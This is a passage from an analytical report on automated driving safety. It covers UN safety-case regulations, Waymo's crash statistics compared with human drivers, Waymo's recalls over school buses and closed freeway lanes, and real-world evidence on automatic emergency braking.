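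The choice can change the verdict. Take a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. A reference driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs

13.9 × 1 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres

to stop, so the automated car should avoid the pedestrian too. If the company assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, its reference driver needs about 35 metres and hits the pedestrian, and an automated car that does the same appears to meet the standard. Half a second in a model, which few people outside the company would ever look at, decides whether the failure counts.

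The San Francisco crash shows a similar problem. Exponent judged the Cruise car against typical human reaction times, but someone who judged it against careful drivers might ask why it did not slow down beforehand.

The Alliance argued that regulators should not write the comparison with a human driver into law until somebody can measure it, and should rely on unreasonable risk in the meantime. Unreasonable risk, however, is at least as vague. Collision Repair Mag reports that the advocacy group Consumer Reports also wants objective, measurable criteria, but to support the comparison rather than replace it. That seems better, because the comparison at least gives an assessor a concrete question to ask about each situation.

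### A left turn as a safety case

The regulations require a safety case made of claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a company wants approval for a car that turns left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, in a country that drives on the right. The main claim is that, on city streets with a 50 km/h limit, the car can make this turn without unreasonable risk and at least as safely as a competent and careful driver. The company divides this claim into smaller ones, one for each hazard it has identified. The numbers below are invented.

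| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The car turns only when the gap in traffic is long enough | The turn takes 5 seconds and the software demands a gap of 7 | Timed turns on a track, with a full load and on wet roads |
| The sensors detect oncoming vehicles early enough | A vehicle at 70 km/h covers 136 metres in 7 seconds, so the sensors must work at that range | Measured detection of cars and motorcycles at 136 metres, in rain, darkness and low sun |
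| The car waits when it cannot see | The software assumes that a vehicle may be coming from any hidden stretch of road | Simulations with a motorcycle behind a waiting lorry, some repeated on a track |
| The car does not have to stop for a pedestrian halfway through the turn | It starts only if nobody is on or approaching the crossing it will drive over | Road recordings of how people approach crossings, and track tests with dummies |
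| A fault during the turn does not leave the car in front of traffic | A second braking and steering system can finish the turn | Engineers disable components on purpose during track tests |

This structure lets an assessor challenge specific points, such as the 70 km/h figure. If road recordings show that some motorcyclists approach at 90 km/h, the sensors need a range of 175 metres and the second claim fails. The fourth claim is also weak, because a child can run onto the crossing after the turn has begun. The car would then have to brake in front of oncoming traffic, and the company needs to show what happens next.

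Test totals deserve the same suspicion. Suppose the company reports 100,000 simulated turns without a collision. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about 1 in 33,000 turns, provided the simulated turns are a fair sample of real ones. If 1,000 cars each make 20 such turns a day, a rate just under that bound would mean a collision roughly every other day. The company would need many more simulated turns, or good reasons to believe the true rate is far lower.

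After approval, the company uses reports from the road to check its safety argument. If cars brake halfway through turns more often than it predicted, one of its claims is probably wrong, and the company can find the error before anyone is hurt.

### Evidence and audit in place of fixed tests

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the regulations rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

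Fixed tests work well for a narrow function, such as automatic emergency braking, where a regulator can specify the speed, the obstacle and the result. Driving as a whole involves too many situations to specify this way. Once a regulator publishes a list of tests, developers can train their software on it. A learned model might then respond correctly to a dummy at the published distances but fail when a person moves differently. A list also includes only events that somebody thought of, so it probably wouldn't include accidents like the one in San Francisco.

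There is also no complete set of tests to use instead. NHTSA acknowledged in 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards on automated driving "do not yet exist", as the Alliance noted in its comments.

But companies write the safety cases for their own products, so someone else has to be able to find the flaws in them. The Alliance argued that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft envisaged. It added that regulating a company's processes depends on the judgement of the people involved and does not guarantee a minimum level of safety. Its members have an interest in arguing this, because they would have to pay for the audits and wait for the approvals, but the point about capacity still seems right. An assessor of the left turn above would need to understand sensors, simulation, statistics and machine learning, and people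 with those skills can usually earn more at the companies they would be assessing.

Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because one approval gives access to many markets and a manufacturer may prefer an authority that asks fewer questions. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to those that only receive an approval from abroad. The British representative replied that they apply only to authorities that grant one. This makes sense administratively, but a country may have cars on its roads whose safety case nobody in its government can check.

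The new rules are also weak because they rely on manufacturers to be honest. Auditors and data recorders would make an omission like Cruise's riskier, but they cannot reveal a hazard that engineers noticed and never wrote down. The Alliance asked for legal protection to stop opponents in court from using a company's internal safety analyses as admissions. This would mainly benefit manufacturers, though it could also encourage engineers to write more frankly.

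The text of No. 185 also needs work. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British paper from September 2026 that found some requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions with no matching requirement. These mismatches matter because the regulation relies on assessors. The paper raised the options of aligning, simplifying or even removing the section on assessment.

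Audits and tests can also complement each other. Commenting on the EU's earlier rules, ETSC, a European road-safety group, argued that an audit is not enough to show that a car obeys another country's traffic laws, and that someone should check by driving it there. Tests can check other claims about a car too. If an authority chose some scenarios itself and kept them secret until the day of the test, developers could not train for them, and the authority would learn whether the safety case describes the car accurately. The regulations allow such tests, and authorities would be wise to use them often.

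### Users who have to take over

Some automated systems can prompt a person in the car to resume driving. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but warned against underestimating what they demand of that person. The FIA doesn't want users to be held responsible while the system is driving. It also worries that drivers confuse hands-free assistance with self-driving, and either trust the assistance too much or switch it off. It sees the regulations as the start of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology", and expects the real test to come from experience on the road.

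The Tempe accident is a good reason to take user inattention during a handover seriously. The draft GTR required the system to check that the user is awake and correctly seated before handing over, but a user can be both and still not know what is happening on the road. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed that the car suspend any films or games it provides as soon as a handover begins, escalate its warnings if the user does not respond, and bring itself to a safer state if the user is still not ready when the time runs out. These additions would be useful, but WP.29 adopted the rules without them.

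### Guidance and national law

Government and industry experts have drafted a guidance document on how to apply the two texts and what evidence to provide. It adds no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date, some weeks after No. 185 should enter into force. The first manufacturers to apply may therefore have to work from a draft.

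Experts are also planning a second phase of rules. Japan has asked them to consider end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. Investigators could draw up a table like the one for Tempe only if the developers had built the model to produce a classification and a predicted path at each moment. In its paper, Japan mentions limited insight into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the cause of an accident.

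The EU has the least to change because its existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles already require a safety management system and documents showing that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks". The EU also supported No. 185 at WP.29. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to shape Britain's technical requirements for approval. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds separate British rules on authorisation, operator licences and supervision in use, but the government still has to write much of the detailed legislation.

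The United States voted for the GTR but will probably not write it into law. American vehicle standards have to be objective, and manufacturers certify their own cars, so a safety case that an authority must judge does not fit this system. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not adopt the text, though it may influence what regulators and companies regard as good evidence. In July 2026 NHTSA invited comments on new guidance with possible chapters on safety management systems and safety cases, and the comment period runs until July 2027. The guidance will be voluntary, like the self-assessments that the NTSB asked NHTSA to make compulsory after the Tempe crash.

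China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that China is writing a national regulation based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that sells in both China and Europe may therefore have to prepare much of the same evidence twice.

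## Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is more than fifty times as far as Cruise's cars had driven when California suspended their permits, and far enough to compare a driverless fleet's crashes directly with those of human drivers. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened. A research institute funded by car insurers also found a large reduction. But in November 2026 California banned the cars from its freeways, and NHTSA began asking why they still passed stopped school buses a year after Waymo had installed a fix.

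### How the comparison works

Companies must report driverless crashes to NHTSA under an order from 2021. Waymo also publishes its mileage, so anyone can divide its crashes by its miles. For the human side, Waymo's researchers take crashes from police records and divide them by estimates of the miles people drove. They then multiply the human rate by Waymo's mileage to get the number of crashes to expect. For crashes with any reported injury, the human rate is 3.77 per million miles, so human drivers would have had

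3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023

such crashes. Waymo had about 183, or 82% fewer.

Waymo's crash rate has to be compared with that of people driving in similar conditions, because human crash rates vary by place. People have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore uses records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so it cannot adjust for the time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison is biased against Waymo if its cars do a larger share of their driving then than people do, and in its favour if they do a smaller share.

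Another mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes, so its rate must be compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as people do would look almost 80% worse if it were compared with the rate for crashes.

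Crash comparisons need to account for severity because companies report bumps that no human driver would mention to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), an early comparison that counted crashes of every kind, found similar rates: 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo in San Francisco and 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Waymo had driven only about a million miles there, and the comparison was with professional drivers. Waymo now focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which are more serious and less likely to go unreported.

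NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the injury-crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% estimate is national and may not fit every city. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported crashes when it compares airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

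Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. In July 2026, by Waymo's account, a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian who was pushing a cart across the street, swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo vehicle. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports that the crash critically injured a woman. If the police classify the injury as serious, the crash will count as a serious-injury crash for Waymo. The rule avoids arguments about blame and includes crashes that a driverless car helps cause by braking unexpectedly.

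In a typical collision between two cars, one driver is mostly to blame. A driver who never caused such a collision, but got hit as often as everyone else, would have about half the average number of collisions. Waymo's 82% reduction therefore suggests that its cars also avoid many crashes that other people would have caused.

The comparison still omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a robotaxi stops for no good reason and two cars behind it collide with each other, neither Waymo's count nor a police database would include the robotaxi. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it biases the comparison in the software's favour if the software makes such stops more often than people do.

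### Waymo's figures through June 2026

The expected and actual numbers below are calculated from the reductions that Waymo reports. The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes, with the human rate taken as exact. This is reasonable because the human rate is based on billions of miles of driving.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
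| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The headline figure of 95% is the least certain of the three because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms it, and lists the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If police reports confirmed three more cases, the reduction would fall to 90%. Figures for single cities can be even less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same mileage. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

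Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies a lot by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 88 rear-end injury crashes instead of 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

In most of Waymo's rear-end crashes, the Waymo was probably the car in front. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from several companies, mostly Waymo. The driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit someone else from behind, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. Abrupt braking could produce the same pattern by giving the driver behind too little time to stop. Jang found no sign of this, since driverless cars in rear-end crashes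 were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary at impact, but that is a fairly indirect check.

The method has been peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was at intersections, as in the newer data. An earlier paper by Waymo's researchers covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported ones. The reduction in injury crashes is nearly the same in the newer data, which covers almost forty times as many miles, and this would be surprising if the early result had been luck.

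Reviewers check methods but do not recount crashes. Outsiders can recount them because Waymo publishes the identifiers of its crash reports, but the mileage figures come only from Waymo. Still, if there were no real reduction in crashes, Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction.

### Empty cars, drunk drivers and old cars

A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars in reported crashes were empty. Among crashes serious enough to come to police attention, somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The 28% figure rises to 44% when only driverless cars with people inside are counted, so the empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

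This means that injury figures partly measure how many people were present, though it doesn't show how often the cars crash. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anybody is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large, which is a good answer. Waymo also counts injuries to everyone involved in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. And putting fewer people at risk is a real benefit, even if it doesn't come from better driving.

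Waymo argues that the human average should include drunk, tired and distracted drivers because they are on the road now, and including them shows what happens when robotaxis replace typical driving. For its internal tests, the company uses the stricter model of a driver who is sober and always watching the hazard. It says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

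The earlier invented example for the UN's careful-driver standard assumed that the average driver crashes 1.9 times as often as a careful one. At that ratio, a fleet with 82% fewer crashes than average drivers would have about 66% fewer than careful drivers (0.18 × 1.9 ≈ 0.34). The true ratio is unknown and probably differs between types of crash, but it would have to exceed five for careful drivers to match the fleet.

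The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims against Waymo for injury to other people or damage to their property with similar claims against human drivers in the zip codes where Waymo operates. Such claims come closer to measuring fault than crash reports do, because people normally claim against the driver they hold responsible. In a peer-reviewed study of 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims.

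Swiss Re later extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars in new areas, gives the results.

| Comparison group | Property-damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
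| Human drivers of the newest cars | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

The newest cars were from model years 2018 to 2021, and many had features such as automatic braking. Vehicle age therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage. People who drive new cars may also be more careful or better off than average, which would make the comparison somewhat tougher for Waymo. But Waymo took part in the research, so the evidence is not independent.

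### The IIHS study

The most important outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurers' research institute. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) searched the reports that driverless-car companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 for crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police.

The researchers first removed hundreds of duplicate records. They then removed incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash had occurred. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this eliminated about a quarter of the reported crashes and left 736. The researchers used the impact, damage and injuries to decide whether to count each remaining crash. If a person complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers assumed that nobody would have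 called the police. They counted every crash in which an airbag opened.

Only 159 of the 736, or 22%, passed this test. Of these, 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies. In 64 of the 89 Waymo cases, the car was driving without a human supervisor. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its driverless mileage.

Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, who drove 222 billion miles in the same places and years. It also had 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer crashes involving no other vehicle. Streetsblog SF's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes, compared with about 200 expected at the human rate, which gives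 a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 75% for the 68% reduction.

Researchers have to judge whether a reasonable person would report a crash from accounts the companies write. Jang used an AI model to apply a similar test to such accounts. In 46% of the crashes where the official form named a police agency, the written account didn't mention this and the model classified the crash as not worth reporting. IIHS may have missed some crashes for the same reason. But even if it missed as many as it found, Waymo would still have had 36% fewer crashes (128 against 200).

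The results differed between cities.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The Austin result is easy to explain, since Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024 and IIHS had very little data. The San Francisco result is harder to explain. The columns cover different crashes in different years, and Waymo's adjustment for busy neighbourhoods raises the human crash rate in a dense city. Streetsblog SF also suggests that inconsistent police reporting could be responsible. If San Francisco police record fewer minor crashes than police elsewhere, human drivers there would look safer than they are. This seems plausible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the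 whole difference. Waymo's claimed advantage depends most on the method in San Francisco.

IIHS concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". It was much more critical of the federal data. NHTSA designed its reporting order mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, and the order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive or whether a person was supervising. Until 2025, scraping a car's underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash. IIHS's president said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

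Jang describes two more ways to misread the same data. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who searches for cars with no driver will find almost only Waymo's. Towing is also a poor sign of severity, because companies collect their cars whenever the software cannot resume driving, even if the damage is slight. The driverless car was the only one towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle needed a tow. A federal requirement to report mileage and describe crashes in one standard way would fix much of this cheaply.

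### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American traffic death rate has been around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, there would be only three or four deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, which supports the company's explanation.

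About three crashes in Waymo's comparison caused serious injury or death, so at most that many can have been fatal. The upper bounds below extend the rule of three to cases where a fatal crash has occurred.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Waymo could just about claim to be no worse than human drivers if it had no fatal crashes, but even one would leave the data compatible with a death rate either higher or much lower than that of human drivers.

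The human rate is also only roughly comparable to Waymo's. It includes rural roads and freeways, where traffic moves faster than on most city streets. It counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, so a collision that kills one person adds one to the human total even if two or three cars were involved. Each fatal crash involving a Waymo counts in full toward Waymo's rate, whoever was to blame. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August 2026 in which, police said, another car hit the man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. One or two such crashes could dominate the fleet's death rate while showing very little about its driving.

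Indirect evidence is more encouraging. Serious injuries and deaths often have the same causes, such as speeding and drunk driving, so a fleet with 95% fewer crashes involving either one probably causes fewer deaths as well. Waymo's researchers also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own simulations, and they include only crashes that human drivers had, so they would not show new kinds of mistakes, such as when a Cruise car pulled over with a woman under it.

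Waymo may soon have driven enough miles to show whether its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. Its total stood at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and it added about 100 million in the next six months. A fleet with two fatal crashes would need about 500 million miles to show that it does better than the human rate of 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo will reach that distance in the second half of 2027.

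### New places and new software

Waymo drives in areas it has chosen and mapped. It compares its crash record with that of human drivers in the same cities, none of which gets much snow. The record is therefore good evidence of how safely Waymo will drive in Phoenix or Los Angeles, weaker evidence for a similar city, and hardly any evidence for a winter in Minneapolis.

Waymo's crash record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo does this because smaller samples would be less precise, but the combined figure changes slowly when something goes wrong. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes to the 183, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. Waymo says it tests each version before release and uses the crash record only as a check afterwards. Regulators need a quicker signal than the total, and violations that hurt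 nobody can provide one.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped and then drove on. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

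Illegal passes of stopped buses hardly affect a crash rate. If, say, one pass in 1,000 injured a child, the 25 recorded violations would produce 0.025 injuries on average. The danger is noticeable only when one looks at the violations themselves. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, and one would need to know how often they do so to judge whether Waymo is worse. But the company can correct a software fault in every car at once, so it seems fair to expect the correction to work.

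NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. In December Waymo announced a voluntary recall of more than 3,000 vehicles to fix a software fault through an update. The company said it had finished installing the update in November, and that it made the cars slow down properly and stay stopped.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had counted occurred after Waymo said the update was complete, which shows that the defect persisted. The update may still have reduced the rate of violations per bus, even if the total rose, because Waymo drove much further in the following year than in the year before and its cars met more buses. NHTSA will try to establish why the defect persisted, and a good start would be to compare violations per bus encountered before and after the update.

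NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

### Closed lanes and police signals

The freeway recalls followed a similar course. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*), but the problem came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In another case, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

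California's DMV then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the workers in construction zones. Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide a few days later. On 19 November it filed two recalls, which appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars.

One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways while it works on a remedy. The other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A careful driver would have remembered the signal and waited. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed this recall.

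In its replies, Waymo said that the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and repeated that its technology does better than comparable human drivers and greatly reduces crashes that injure people (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Even if both statements are true, they don't address the DMV's concern. Eleven incidents without an injury are weak evidence that the next one will be harmless, since by the rule of three the risk of injury per incident could still be as high as about one in four. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, because its cars have driven too few miles on them.

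## Automatic emergency braking

Far more people depend on automatic emergency braking (AEB) than on robotaxis, which are still a tiny share of traffic. According to NHTSA, AEB detects an imminent crash and brakes if the driver has not done so, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. Uber switched off such a system in its Volvo before the Tempe accident. Cars with AEB run into the vehicle in front about half as often as cars without it, but AEB prevents far fewer crashes with pedestrians. A US rule would force carmakers to improve AEB from 2029, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed a two-year delay.

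### From sensor to brake

Most systems use a camera behind the windscreen, a radar at the front of the car, or both. Radar measures distance from the time an echo takes to return, and closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency. It works in the dark but is poor at telling a stopped car from a metal sign or a bridge. A camera is much better at identifying objects but needs light. In modern systems, a neural network trained on labelled road images picks out vehicles and pedestrians in each picture. Other software combines these detections with the radar's and tracks each object over time.

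The system then calculates the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) is 60 metres from a stopped car, the time to collision is 60 ÷ 20 = 3 seconds. The system usually warns the driver first and brakes if the time falls below a lower threshold. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 8 metres per second squared. To stop, the car needs

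20 × 0.3 + 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 31 metres,

so it has to start braking at least 1.55 seconds before the collision.

| Threshold | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 second | 20 metres | Hits the stopped car at about 30 mph |
| 1.6 seconds | 32 metres | Stops 1 metre short |
| 2.5 seconds | 50 metres | Stops 19 metres short, but often brakes when the driver was about to steer away |

Choosing when to brake gets harder at higher speeds. A driver who swerves with a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared moves 2 metres sideways in about 0.9 seconds, however fast the car is going. The time needed for braking grows with speed, to about 2 seconds at 62 mph and 2.8 seconds at 90 mph. On a fast road, the system therefore has to brake while many drivers still intend to change lanes.

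Engineers must also decide how sure the software should be that an obstacle is real before braking. In an invented example, a car passes 10,000 harmless objects a year that look a little like obstacles, and needs AEB once in 20 years. If the software mistakes one harmless object in 10,000 for an obstacle, the car brakes needlessly 20 times for every time it prevents a crash. Requiring more certainty reduces needless braking, but the system will miss some real obstacles or respond to them too late.

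Only part of an automatic emergency braking system uses machine learning. A trained neural network interprets the camera images, and in some cars part of the tracking is also learned. Radar ranging relies on physics, and the system typically uses ordinary code, which an engineer can read and check, to calculate the time to collision, apply the thresholds and command the brakes.

### The PARTS study

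The best field evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Its 2025 report, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, combined nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with data on 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states.

The records showed which cars left the factory with AEB, but not how far each car had driven. The analysts therefore used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a substitute for mileage. AEB should reduce how often a car hits the vehicle in front, but it should not affect how often the car is hit from behind.

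| | Hit the vehicle in front | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Cars without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

Dividing 0.32 by 0.76 gives 0.42, a reduction of 58%. But cars with AEB are newer, and newer cars tend to crash less anyway. After adjusting for model year, driver age, weather and other factors, PARTS estimated a reduction of 49%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 50%.

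That narrow interval accounts only for chance, not for possible errors in the method. For example, if AEB made cars brake so abruptly that other drivers hit them from behind 5% more often, the true reduction would be about 46%. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment* used the actual mileage of two classes of vehicle, and PARTS considers that the comparison supports its method. IIHS's own research also found a reduction of about half.

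PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) broke down the same kind of data by injury and model year.

| Rear-end crashes | All model years | 2015–2017 | 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any severity | 49% fewer | 46% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55% fewer | 49% fewer | 59% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 42% fewer | 36% fewer | 44% fewer |

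The improvement over time is clear when crashes of all severities are counted together. For serious and fatal crashes alone, it could be due to chance, because these make up only about 1% of the total. PARTS suggests that AEB helps less in the worst crashes because they often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers.

Not all of the reduction can be credited to AI. Every car with AEB in the study also had a collision warning, so some drivers presumably braked in time because of the alarm. PARTS did not separate camera-only systems from those that also use radar, and its data do not show how much of the improvement since 2015 came from better networks rather than better sensors or brakes. It also counted cars whose owners had turned AEB off, so its results understate how effective AEB is when it is on.

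The organisation's structure is also a reason for some caution. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, the US government pays for the work, but every participant must agree to decisions, so a carmaker could block a study it disliked. The non-profit MITRE Corporation does the analysis and keeps individual makers anonymous. Companies might not share their data without this anonymity, but it prevents buyers from finding out whose AEB works worst.

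PARTS also found that AEB prevented 52% of rear-end crashes for drivers under 25 but only 35% for those aged 75 and over. It worked less well in the dark, on curves and in heavier vehicles, and when the vehicle in front was a motorcycle, a bus or a lorry. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with AEB made up a larger share of rear-end crashes on snow and ice than expected. This may be because tyres grip less and snow can cover sensors, but AEB may also be more common in snowy states, which PARTS did not adjust for.

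### Pedestrians, darkness and reflective clothing

PARTS found that cars with pedestrian AEB had only 9% fewer frontal crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists or other people outside vehicles (95% interval 3% to 14%). Comparing the raw counts in the same way as for rear-end crashes gives a reduction of 26%. The adjustment removes most of that reduction, so the 9% estimate depends heavily on whether PARTS adjusted correctly.

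A smaller effect is plausible because pedestrians often appear late. Someone who walks out from behind a parked van 2 metres from the car's path, at 1.4 metres per second, is visible for about 1.4 seconds before reaching that path. The car in the earlier example has to start braking at least 1.55 seconds before a collision, so it could not stop in time. The study also included cyclists and scooter riders, whom some of the systems were not designed to detect.

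IIHS reported a larger effect in 2022, with 27% fewer pedestrian crashes for cars with the system. But it found no difference on dark roads without street lights. This is a serious gap because about three quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. PARTS did not find that lighting changed the effect on pedestrian crashes, but it may have had too few cases to detect a difference.

In 2025 IIHS published tests of whether reflective clothing helps automatic emergency braking respond to pedestrians. Its engineers drove three small SUVs at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road at night, and varied the clothing and the street lighting. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester hit it once. The Honda and the Mazda sometimes responded less well to reflective strips, which make a person easier for human drivers to see, than to black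 clothes.

Distribution shift may explain the failure, since bright strips break up the outline of a body and the training images may have included few people who looked like that. This is a guess, because IIHS could not examine the software. The Subaru's result shows that the failure is avoidable. The failure matters most for road workers and police officers, who wear such clothing because they have to stand near traffic.

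### The US standard

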